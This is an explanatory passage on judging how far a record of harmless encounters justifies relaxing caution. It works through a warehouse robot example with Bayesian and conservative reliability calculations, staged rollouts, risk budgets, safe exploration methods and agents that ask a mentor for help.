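In a 1979 experiment by Bouton and Bolles, rats learned to fear a signal in one place and lost the fear in another. When the rats then met the signal in a third, unfamiliar place, they were afraid again. The harmful encounters influenced their behaviour there more than the harmless ones did. This asymmetry is sensible for a robot, at least where an accident is far more serious than a delay.

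A robot could likewise keep separate records for dry and wet floors. If the designer combines them, the robot can make thousands of passes over dry floors and miss a danger that exists only when the floor is wet. But if the designer divides the records too finely, none will ever be long enough to justify relaxing caution.

### Reusing part of an old record

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how a designer can count part of an old record, rather than all or none of it, when there is good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

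The researchers' example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events in traffic. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of scenarios in winter and 9 per cent in summer. The researchers give this as a reason for 90 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer. For each season, they also assume 80 per cent confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000.

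The researchers want to show that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only partial prior beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in safety consistent with them. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, and no winter record, this confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises it to about 89.9 per cent, the same increase that about 120 more summer scenarios without failure would give.

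Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, which approaches a ceiling that depends on the starting beliefs. This is appropriate because driving in winter cannot settle whether summer is no worse. Summer may bring fewer wet roads but more cyclists, for example. The 90 per cent figure is a judgement, since the researchers do not derive it from the shares of difficult scenarios. The example also goes from harder conditions to easier ones. Someone using a summer record to justify driving in winter would have much less reason to believe that the new conditions were no worse.

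The method assumes that the car itself stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so a designer cannot simply apply their figure of 120 to a robot with a new controller.

### Keeping enough detail

An assessor can separate or discount encounters only if the log contains the relevant details. Salako and Muhammad give an example log for a car's safety monitor, which repeatedly decides whether to intervene. Each entry includes the software version and the driving conditions. One entry covers 50,000 decisions by a single version on dry urban roads in daylight, at junctions with traffic lights and at speeds between 10 and 15 metres per second. Decisions at other speeds belong in a different entry.

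Four of the 50,000 decisions are wrong. The monitor intervenes needlessly in two cases and misses a danger in the other two. Salako and Muhammad ask how much it matters if a log shows that the monitor failed but not which kind of mistake it made.

Until the monitor makes a mistake, it needs the same number of correct decisions to earn 95 per cent confidence whether or not the assessor could tell the two kinds of mistake apart. After one mistake, the number needed can differ greatly. In one calculation, the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the kind of mistake into account then requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it.

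If the assessor starts with weaker beliefs, no number of correct decisions is enough. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, even one miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. Designers may therefore discover only after the first accident that their log lacks an essential detail, which they can no longer record for the earlier encounters.

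Repeated encounters can also share conditions that make harm unlikely for a while. Salako and Muhammad examine this by letting one decision influence the next. Conservative confidence at first rises as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls because even an unreliable monitor can go a long time without failing if favourable conditions persist.

### A checklist for the safe record

A designer should apply these checks to one hazard at a time, because the same pass can be good evidence about one hazard and useless for another. Suppose a robot has logged 1,000 uneventful passes beside the machine whose arm reacts only to fast movement. The arm can crack the robot's battery casing, which staff inspect once a week.

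1. Could the hazard have struck, given the precautions in force? If not, leave the encounter out. The robot made 700 of its passes slowly, which leaves 300.
2. Has enough time passed for harm to come to light? If not, hold the encounter back. Forty of the remaining passes took place after the latest inspection, which leaves 260.
3. Do the conditions match those in which the robot will rely on the record? If not, keep the encounter in a separate record or give it a reduced weight, with a stated reason. Sixty passes took place before a technician refitted the arm, which leaves 200.
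4. How likely is it that someone would have noticed harm? Weight the encounter accordingly, and give it no weight if nobody checked. In trials with deliberately cracked casings, inspectors found only half of the cracks. With this correction, the counting rule puts the harm probability at about 1 in 101. If the robot had counted all 1,000 passes in full, the estimate would have been 1 in 1,002.
5. Does the log contain enough detail for someone to repeat these checks? It should include the time, speed, floor conditions and software version, and which inspections covered the pass. If an inspector later finds an old crack, staff will need these details to work out which passes they wrongly counted as safe.

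## Calculating how much a safe record proves

After these checks, the robot's record contains only passes on which the hazard could have caused harm and someone might have noticed it. The designer must still decide how many such passes are enough. For simplicity, we assume from here on that the robot notices every harm and that the probability of harm stays the same.

### The caution threshold

Suppose that a precaution costs *c* at each encounter and reliably prevents a harm that would cost *H*. Without the precaution, the average loss is *p* × *H*, so the precaution is worthwhile as long as *pH* is greater than *c*. The two losses are equal when the harm probability is at the caution threshold, *t*:

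*t* = *c* / *H*

For the robot, a slow pass loses 1 unit and an accident loses 10,000, so the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If the robot could only scratch a panel, at a loss of 100 units, the threshold would be 1 in 100. If it could injure someone, and the designer put that loss at a million units, the threshold would be 1 in a million. A precaution that prevents only half the harms has half the benefit, which doubles the threshold.

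### Average harm and confidence

Under the counting rule, the estimated harm probability after *n* safe passes is 1 / (*n* + 2), which reaches the robot's threshold after about 10,000 passes. This estimate is an average over every value of *p* that is still plausible, and some of those values are above the threshold. With the same uniform prior, the chance that *p* is below *t* is

1 − (1 − *t*)^(*n* + 1)

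After 10,000 safe passes, the probability that the machine is safe enough to pass at normal speed is about 63 per cent, which leaves a 37 per cent chance that it is too dangerous.

To be 95 per cent confident, the designer needs *n* to be large enough that (1 − *t*)^(*n* + 1) falls to 0.05. When *t* is small, this expression is close to *e*^(−*nt*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so *n* has to be about 3/*t*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* encounters without harm, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the harm probability is below 3/*n*. The robot therefore needs about 30,000 safe passes.

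| Confidence that the harm probability is below 1 in 10,000 | Safe passes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6,900 |
| 63% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 46,000 |

Statisticians who avoid priors reach the same rule in another way. If *p* were above 3/*n*, the chance of getting through *n* encounters without harm would be less than 5 per cent. This describes how surprising the record would be if *p* were that high and does not give a probability that the machine is safe. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the two kinds of confidence mean very different things, although with a uniform prior the required records differ by only one encounter.

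Whether the robot needs 10,000 passes or 30,000 depends on what the designer wants to know. If the aim is to minimise the average loss on the next pass, the average value of *p* is enough, because the average loss is 10,000 times that value. This average reflects both the chance that the machine is worse than the threshold and the chance that it is much safer. Waiting for 95 per cent confidence adds about 20,000 slow passes, a loss equal to that from two accidents. The wait may still be sensible if the decision will be hard to reverse, or if the designer suspects that 10,000 units is too low a figure for an accident.

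However, the average probability of harm can be too high even when a designer is more than 95 per cent confident that a machine is safe enough. Suppose the designer is 96 per cent sure that the machine is harmless, but thinks that, if it is not, it causes harm on one pass in 100. The average is then 0.04 × 0.01, or 4 in 10,000. This is four times the threshold, so the robot should still pass slowly.

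### Forecasting the next run of encounters

A warehouse manager may be less interested in a single pass than in whether the robot will get through the next month without an accident. If *p* were known, the chance that the next *m* passes would all be safe would be (1 − *p*)^*m*. Since it is not known, we have to average this over the values of *p* that remain plausible. After *n* safe passes, a uniform prior gives each value a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the forecast is

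∫(1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that range is 1 / (*k* + 1), so the chance that the next *m* passes are all safe is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 100 safe passes, the chance of another 100 is 101/201, only just better than even. The odds of matching the record stay about even as it grows, so 10,000 safe passes give about even odds of another 10,000. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. Someone who starts with no useful beliefs about the software and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect even odds of another 1,000.

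A more confident forecast requires a much longer safe record. For a 99 per cent chance that the next *m* passes are all safe, the record must contain about 99 times *m* safe passes. A robot that passes the machine 100 times a day would need just over eight years of safe passes to reach that confidence for the next 30 days.

### When there may be no hazard at all

These forecasts are gloomy partly because a uniform prior leaves no room for complete safety. Under this prior, the chance that *p* is exactly 0 is nil, so a long enough run of passes is bound to end in an accident. But some machines can't harm a passing robot. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is one of them, and a 50 per cent chance that it causes harm with probability *q* on each pass. After *n* safe passes, confidence that there is no hazard is

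1 / (1 + (1 − *q*)^*n*)

| Safe passes | Confidence in no hazard if *q* is 0.001 | Confidence in no hazard if *q* is 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 50.2% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 51% |
| 300,000 | practically 100% | 95% |

Three thousand safe passes are therefore good evidence against the more frequent hazard but almost none against the rarer one. The robot does not have to rule out the rarer hazard, because a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 is below its threshold. It should pass at normal speed from the start even if the designer is certain that this hazard exists. If the threshold were 1 in a million, because the machine could injure a person, the robot would need about 220,000 safe passes before the average harm probability fell below it.

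With the more frequent hazard, the average probability of harm starts at 5 in 10,000. It falls below the robot's usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 after about 2,200 safe passes, when the chance that there is a hazard has dropped to 10 per cent. The counting rule would keep the robot slow for more than four times as long.

The forecast changes even more. After 3,000 safe passes, this prior gives about a 95 per cent chance that the next million will be safe too, compared with 0.3 per cent under the uniform prior. The chance is higher because this prior allows for there being no hazard, in which case every future pass will be safe.

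Caution also returns faster, because a single accident proves that there is a hazard. The estimate then jumps to 1 in 1,000 and the robot slows down at once, however long its safe record. Under the counting rule, the robot stayed at normal speed after an accident that followed 20,000 safe passes. The improvement depends on the designer's starting beliefs, so the designer needs reasons for both the 50 per cent and the 1 in 1,000.

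### Conservative Bayesian inference

Designers rarely have enough evidence to justify a complete prior, so they may choose a convenient one, such as the uniform prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the prior's exact shape can make a large difference. With a uniform prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure to support a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and calculated the worst forecast consistent with them. The software then needed 46,861 successful demands to support the same 99 per cent chance. Most of the shorter record's apparent strength came from the prior's shape within those ranges.

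Conservative Bayesian inference leaves out such details. Zhao and colleagues use it to calculate how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatal accident to support 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven.

1. The assessor states only those beliefs that the evidence supports. In the main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the car meets its engineers' goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from checks on a simple separate system that can bring the car to a stop. The assessor is also certain that the death rate is at least 1 in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail whatever the software does.
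2. Infinitely many complete priors agree with these beliefs. The assessor looks for the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test drive.
3. Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior has all its probability at just two points. If nobody has died, 90 per cent lies exactly at the engineers' goal and 10 per cent lies just above the human death rate. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to distinguish from a safe one, so a safe record does the least to rule it out.
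4. The assessor updates this prior with Bayes' rule. After *n* miles without a death, the lowest possible confidence is

   θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

   where θ is the starting confidence that the car meets the goal, ε is the death rate at the goal, and *b* is the rate that the car must not exceed.
5. The assessor finds the value of *n* at which this confidence reaches 95 per cent.

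The answer is 69 million miles, against 275 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the car meets the goal needs 476 million. We can apply the same formula to the warehouse robot, with a goal of 1 harm in a million passes and a limit of 1 in 10,000:

| Starting confidence that the goal is met | Miles needed by the car | Passes needed by the robot |
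|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |

With a starting confidence of 50 per cent, the conservative method requires almost the same record as the rule of three. Good evidence gathered before the first pass can reduce the number of slow passes the robot needs by more than 20,000. A designer who has reason to doubt the machine should wait much longer than the rule of three suggests.

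The method cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the engineers' goal, however long it drives, because the assessor stated no confidence in any lower rate apart from the limit set by tyres and engines. The advantage of a strong prior also disappears if people die during the test. In another example with 43 deaths, the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. A classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires about 79 billion, even with 90 per cent starting confidence. The conservative method requires more because that many deaths are much more likely in a car that just misses the required rate than in one that meets the engineers' goal, and the assessor has stated no belief about the rates in between.

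The worst prior depends on what the designer is calculating. Suppose the designer is 50 per cent confident that the warehouse machine is harmless, but has no idea how often it causes harm if it isn't. A very frequent hazard would soon have caused harm, and a very rare one would add little to the average probability of harm. The average is therefore highest for a hazard between these extremes, which after 2,800 safe passes is a machine that causes harm about once in 2,200 passes. Even in that case, the average probability of harm per pass is just under 1 in 10,000, so the robot can pass at normal speed.

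Using that same prior to calculate confidence that the machine is below the threshold gives 78 per cent. But the lowest confidence consistent with the designer's beliefs is 57 per cent, if the hazard is just above the threshold. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior in this way always gives an overly optimistic result. To be cautious about both the average and the confidence, a designer has to find the worst case for each separately.

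All of these figures also assume that encounters are independent. If encounters might be correlated, conservative confidence can eventually fall as successes accumulate, as it did for the car's safety monitor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, to avoid this, the assessor needs enough confidence in the system before testing begins. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in long clusters.

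### Limits on what testing can prove

Aviation engineers were already facing this problem in the early 1990s. Regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they calculated that an observer with no useful prior beliefs would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run for another billion without failing.

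Strong prior beliefs shorten the test, but most of the final confidence then comes from those beliefs rather than from the test. In another of their examples, the software must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. Such a test can satisfy only an observer who already believed that the chance was close to even.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. It would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. That one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

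Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that failed repeatedly during testing. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

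In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths, a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

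Waymo's robotaxis have since almost covered the shorter of these distances while in service. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that they had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. The figure of 275 million assumes that nobody dies and that the car never changes, so distance alone is not enough. The public also began sharing the risk before this evidence was available. Operators can limit that risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as the safe record grows.

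In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had also made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the simulation and its checks could be trusted. For the warehouse robot, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine is dangerous and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out the cause. Even an unlimited number of safe simulated passes can't raise confidence that the machine is harmless above 91 per cent. To be more confident, the designer has to check the simulator against the real machine.

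Littlewood and Strigini also denied that they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For example, a few lines of code that shut down a reactor are easier to verify than an air traffic control network.

### Evidence that can replace part of a safe record

A designer who understands how the machine works may have good reason for confidence before the first pass. If the machine's arm can reach 60 centimetres and the robot always stays 2 metres away, the arm cannot hit the robot. Such knowledge can raise the starting confidence in the conservative calculation from 50 to 90 per cent, or justify a belief that there is no hazard of that kind. It does not rule out other hazards, such as an oil leak. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about mathematical proofs of software, which apply to a formal description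 of the system and its surroundings, not to the system in the real world. The installed arm may likewise be longer than the drawing shows.

Engineers can also test many mechanical parts under more stress than the parts will meet in use. A shelf that holds twice its normal load will very probably hold the normal one. This works because a shelf's chance of failing rises fairly smoothly with weight. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, so success under a heavy workload is much weaker evidence that it will work under a light one.

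Independent safeguards can further shorten the record needed. For example, a light beam might stop the machine's arm whenever a robot enters the aisle. If the arm swings on at most 1 pass in 100, and the beam independently fails at most 1 time in 100, both happen together on at most 1 pass in 10,000. By the rule of three, the designer needs about 300 passes without a swing and about 300 successful trials of the beam to be 95 per cent confident of each limit separately. Testing the whole arrangement for accidents would take about 30,000 passes.

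The saving depends on the safeguards being independent. If a loose cable both disables the beam and makes the arm swing on 1 pass in 1,000, the probability of harm is at least ten times the threshold, however well each part does in its own tests. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability levels aviation requires. A designer should therefore look for causes that could defeat both safeguards at once, such as a shared power supply, before multiplying their failure rates.

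Other robots' records can also count as evidence. If 100 identical robots have each made 300 safe passes beside similar machines in similar surroundings, their records can be combined into 30,000 safe passes. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing is needed when the conditions may not be alike. In their example, a car is moving to a second city after driving 69 million miles in the first without a fatal accident, enough to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further testing is needed. At 99 per cent certainty, the car must drive about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the first city required.

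A difference in starting beliefs explains the last figure, which seems odd because the assessor has more evidence than at the start. In the first city, the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the car met its engineers' goal. For the second, the assessor believes only that the car is probably no worse there than in the first. If the checks that justified the 90 per cent also apply in the second city, the assessor can include that confidence in the calculation there too.

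Records of different but similar machines are harder to use. If ten earlier models from the same manufacturer all met the goal of 1 harm in a million passes, the counting rule gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next model will too, and a robot that started with this confidence would need only about 5,500 safe passes. But someone would first have to show that the earlier models met the goal, which by the rule of three takes about 3 million safe passes for each model. A designer who knows only that nobody complained about the earlier models should therefore start with much less confidence.

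## Setting the steps by which caution falls

A record of 30,000 safe passes can justify normal speed, but the designer still has to decide how the robot behaves before it has that record. It could pass slowly every time until then and switch to normal speed in a single step, or it could speed up gradually. The table compares four possible schedules.

| Schedule | What the designer must supply | Where it works best |
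|---|---|---|
| Fixed decay: each safe encounter removes the same fraction of the remaining caution | A rate of decay | Frequent encounters in which any harm would be minor |
| Threshold: caution falls when an upper bound on the harm probability is low enough | The losses from caution and from harm, and some starting beliefs | One stable hazard that the agent meets many times |
| Risk budget: the chance of harm over a whole period stays below a set total | The acceptable total and the length of the period | Harm that the operator cannot afford even once |
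| Asking for help: the agent consults a person when a situation is unlike those the person has already judged | A measure of similarity and a reliable person | Varied situations in which mistakes are irreversible |

### Fixed decay and thresholds

Fixed decay is the closest of the four to habituation. Suppose the robot starts with 1 unit of extra time per pass and cuts this by 1 per cent after each safe pass. Half the extra time is gone after 69 passes and 95 per cent after about 300. By the rule of three, 300 safe passes give 95 per cent confidence that the harm probability is below 1 in 100. This bound is low enough if the machine can only scratch a panel, at a loss of 100 units, but a hundred times too high if an accident would mean a loss of 10,000 units.

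If caution decays at a fixed rate, it eventually falls faster than the evidence allows, and a slower rate only delays this. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the risk after *n* safe passes, so halving the bound always takes another *n* safe passes. Caution that decays by 1% per pass halves every 69 passes, however long the record is.

Each increase in speed can have its own threshold for the harm probability. Suppose the robot can also pass at half speed, which loses 0.5 units of time and limits the loss from a collision to 1,000 units. Going from slow to half speed saves 0.5 units and risks 1,000, so it is worthwhile if the harm probability is below 1 in 2,000. Going from half speed to normal saves another 0.5 units but adds 9,000 to the loss from a collision, so the harm probability must be below 1 in 18,000. If the harm probability is the same at every speed and the designer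 wants 95 per cent confidence at each step, the robot can speed up after about 6,000 safe passes and again after about 54,000 in total. The final step needs a longer record than it would with only two speeds, because half speed already saves half the time and prevents most of the damage.

The starting beliefs can matter more than the record. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a safety analysis that puts the probability of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong, and the true figure could then be 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it due to the chance of error. Strigini suggests looking for a backup claim, a weaker limit that would hold even if the main analysis failed. With a backup claim of 1 in 10,000, the average falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the warehouse robot could pass at normal speed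 from the first day. According to Strigini, safety analyses often already contain the evidence for such claims, but nobody uses it.

Designers can also apply a threshold to single actions. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a robot controller that scores each proposed action for danger and carries it out only if the score is below a cut-off. Past decisions with known outcomes determine the cut-off. With *N* such decisions, the lowest harm rate the method can certify is 1/(*N* + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 decisions, about as many as the counting rule does. The paper states this limit for the actions the robot carries out, but its formula measures harm as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot held back. If the robot acts on only a tenth of occasions, the harm rate among its actions could be ten times the stated limit.

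After relaxing caution, the designer should keep measuring safety by the old standard. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a safeguard that switches off machine-learned perception when a vehicle strays too far from its intended position. Operators then relax the safeguard to allow a larger deviation. The paper argues that the safety record should still count failures by the original limit, and shows that the estimated risk can exceed its target before anyone has observed harm. Likewise, if the robot used to stop 2 metres from the machine and now stops at 1 metre, its log should still show every approach closer than 2 metres, so that relaxing the rule doesn't make the record look cleaner.

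### Why a limit on each stage does not limit the total

Suppose a manager lets the robot pass at normal speed in stages, and approves each stage only if the forecast gives a 95 per cent chance that it will end without harm. The robot starts with 1,000 safe passes. Under the uniform prior's forecast, (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1), the longest stage that the manager can approve after *n* safe passes is

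*m* = (*n* + 1) / 19

This gives 52 passes for the first stage and 55 for the second. Each stage is about 5 per cent as long as the record so far, and multiplies the record by 1/0.95. The number of stages needed to go from 1,000 safe passes to 10,000 is therefore

ln 10 / ln(1/0.95) ≈ 45

Before the first stage, the chance that all 45 stages will end safely is 1,001/10,001, or about 10 per cent. A manager who never approves more than a 5 per cent risk at any stage has therefore approved a plan with a 90 per cent chance of at least one accident. Each forecast is correct when the manager makes it, but it leaves out the risk the robot took in earlier stages.

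Risk also accumulates across machines. If the robot works beside 20 kinds of machine, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing harm during the year, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent.

A risk budget avoids this by fixing the total risk in advance. If the manager allows a 5 per cent chance of harm over the robot's whole future, the robot can make at most 52 passes at normal speed under the uniform prior. Dividing the budget among smaller stages does not help, because the forecast depends only on the total number of passes. The robot could first collect more evidence from slow passes. If these are harmless and as informative as normal ones, 190,000 of them would allow 10,000 normal passes within the same 5 per cent. But the slow passes would lose 190,000 units, as much as 19 accidents. A budget this strict is sensible only if the harm would be far worse than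 that, or if the designer has better starting evidence than a uniform prior.

Where some failures are acceptable, the budget can be a number of failures. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) designed a search method that adjusts the risk it takes according to a given budget of failures, and report that it used the budget more efficiently than existing methods. This would suit an engineer tuning a gripper on a test bench, where breaking ten bottles is acceptable, but not the same gripper in use in a pharmacy.

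### Gaining confidence from past operation

The staged forecasts improve if the prior allows for there being no hazard. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, start with a stated confidence, *P*, that the system has no fault that could cause harm. They assume nothing about how often a faulty system would cause it. If that frequency is *q*, the chance that the next *m* encounters are safe after *n* safe ones is

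[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

Bishop and his co-authors use conservative Bayesian inference, so they take the value of *q* that makes this forecast worst. That value is again neither very high nor very low. The result depends only on *P* and the length of the future period relative to the record. The confidence horizon is their term for the longest future period that meets the required confidence.

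The first two columns below give their results for a 95 per cent forecast. The other two show the method applied to the robot's progress from 1,000 passes to 10,000.

| Starting confidence that there is no hazard | Next stage as a multiple of the record | Stages needed | Highest chance of harm along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 13 | 40% |
| 82% | 1 | 4 | 13% |
| 92% | 5 | 2 | 6% |
| 93% | 10 | 1 | 5% |

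The limit on each stage still doesn't limit the total chance of harm to 5 per cent, except in the last row, where a single stage is enough. But if the designer is 50 per cent confident that there is no hazard, the total now cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many stages follow.

Long forecasts still depend mainly on the starting beliefs. Over a period 100 times as long as the record, a 95 per cent forecast requires a starting confidence of about 95 per cent. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for moderate extensions, during which more evidence can accumulate.

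A growing fleet reaches its confidence horizon sooner. With 92 per cent starting confidence, one safe year with a fixed number of vehicles supports a 95 per cent forecast for the next five years, by the end of which total operation is six times what it was after the first year. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time and reaches six times its first-year level after √6, or about 2.45, years. One safe year then supports a forecast for only another 1.45 years.

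The change from a pilot to full production is especially abrupt. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, and then ten more join every month. A fleet that stayed at five would have a horizon of 120 months, but the new vehicles cut this to 10. If only three vehicles a month join during the first year of production, the horizon stays above 15 months. The operator can thus control risk through the number of machines as well as the behaviour of each one.

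The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and that past encounters are a fair sample of future ones. The second assumption can fail, for example, because one test vehicle cannot visit every region where a later fleet will drive. Salako and Muhammad describe extensions of the calculation that still use evidence from before a change, if there is reason to think the change was an improvement.

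A single accident also reduces confidence that there is no hazard to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for a self-driving truck in a mine, which should never have an accident in its working life, and for the first months of a new car. It is unsuitable for a car that millions of people will drive, since even an acceptably safe one will eventually crash. For such systems they suggest replacing "no hazard" with a harm probability below some small limit. The forecast can then never improve on that limit, as with the engineers' goal in the calculation for self-driving cars.

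Allowing for the possibility that there is no hazard also helps when encounters may be correlated. Salako and Zhao show that a longer record without failures then never reduces conservative confidence, whereas it can do so if the assessor rules out that possibility.

### Expanding from behaviour that is known to be safe

In these stages the robot does the same thing for longer. It could also change its behaviour a little at a time, much as the bolder mice went from short visits to long ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tests an early method for this, SafeOpt, on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for injured patients.

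SafeOpt needs a measure of safety that it can read after every trial, such as the gap between the robot and the machine's arm. It also needs at least one setting that is safe to begin with, and a limit, *L*, on how fast the measure can change between settings. If the lowest plausible value of the measure at a tried setting is ℓ, and *h* is the lowest acceptable value, a new setting at distance *d* counts as safe when

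ℓ − *Ld* ≥ *h*

Suppose the gap must be at least 20 centimetres, and that raising the robot's speed by 1 metre per second reduces it by at most 100 centimetres. At 0.5 metres per second, the gap is very likely at least 60 centimetres. That leaves 40 centimetres to spare, so speeds up to 0.9 metres per second count as safe. If the robot tries 0.9 and finds a gap of at least 50 centimetres, it can go up to 1.2. If the gap there is at least 30 centimetres, the next limit is 1.3. The steps get shorter as the gap approaches the 20-centimetre minimum.

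SafeOpt estimates the measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at each setting from nearby trials and gives a margin of uncertainty. From the settings it considers safe, it picks those that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe, then tries the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, every trial is safe with high probability and the method eventually finds a setting nearly as good as the best it can reach safely. SafeOpt cannot cross a range of dangerous settings to reach safe ones beyond it, so if the arm shakes dangerously when the robot passes at between 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second, the robot will never discover that 1.8 is safe.

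The method learns much faster than counting accidents, because each trial shows how close the robot came to harm. But its safety depends on the smoothness assumption. If the gap could shrink by 200 centimetres for each extra metre per second, the step from 0.5 to 0.9 metres per second might already end in a collision.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that engineers currently cannot derive one of the required smoothness bounds from what they normally know about a system. In practice, they replace the theoretical safety margin with a constant, usually 2. The paper concludes that methods of this type cannot ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on that bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating the bound from data instead. An estimate that is too low can lead to unsafe trials,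 and one that is too high can end the exploration early.

A recent successor, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), deals with robots that have to touch unfamiliar things, such as a robot pushing its way through identical-looking bottles of unknown weight and friction. The measure of danger is how far a bottle tips. The robot learns about each bottle separately and moves only where its estimates for all of them are acceptable. Because a push may not go as planned, the robot also considers the range of places where it might end up. In the simpler version of the method, which has a limited number of possible positions, the robot must be able to return to its starting point without passing through danger.

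Shinde and colleagues add an option for a stuck robot to reduce its safety margin by 1 per cent at a time, down to a set minimum, until it finds somewhere to go. After 69 reductions the margin is half its original size, although the robot may have learned nothing new about the bottles. This is also fixed decay, but it is triggered by getting stuck instead of by safe encounters. They also mention the alternative of showing the trade-off to a user before the robot moves, which is preferable when a broken bottle would matter.

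### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent cannot learn by trial and error if its first mistake may be irreversible. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, the agent cannot work out which to choose and needs information from someone else.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that either acts or asks a mentor for help in each situation. When it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding it altogether. Plaut et al. compare this chance with the mentor's.

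They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that, even under this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

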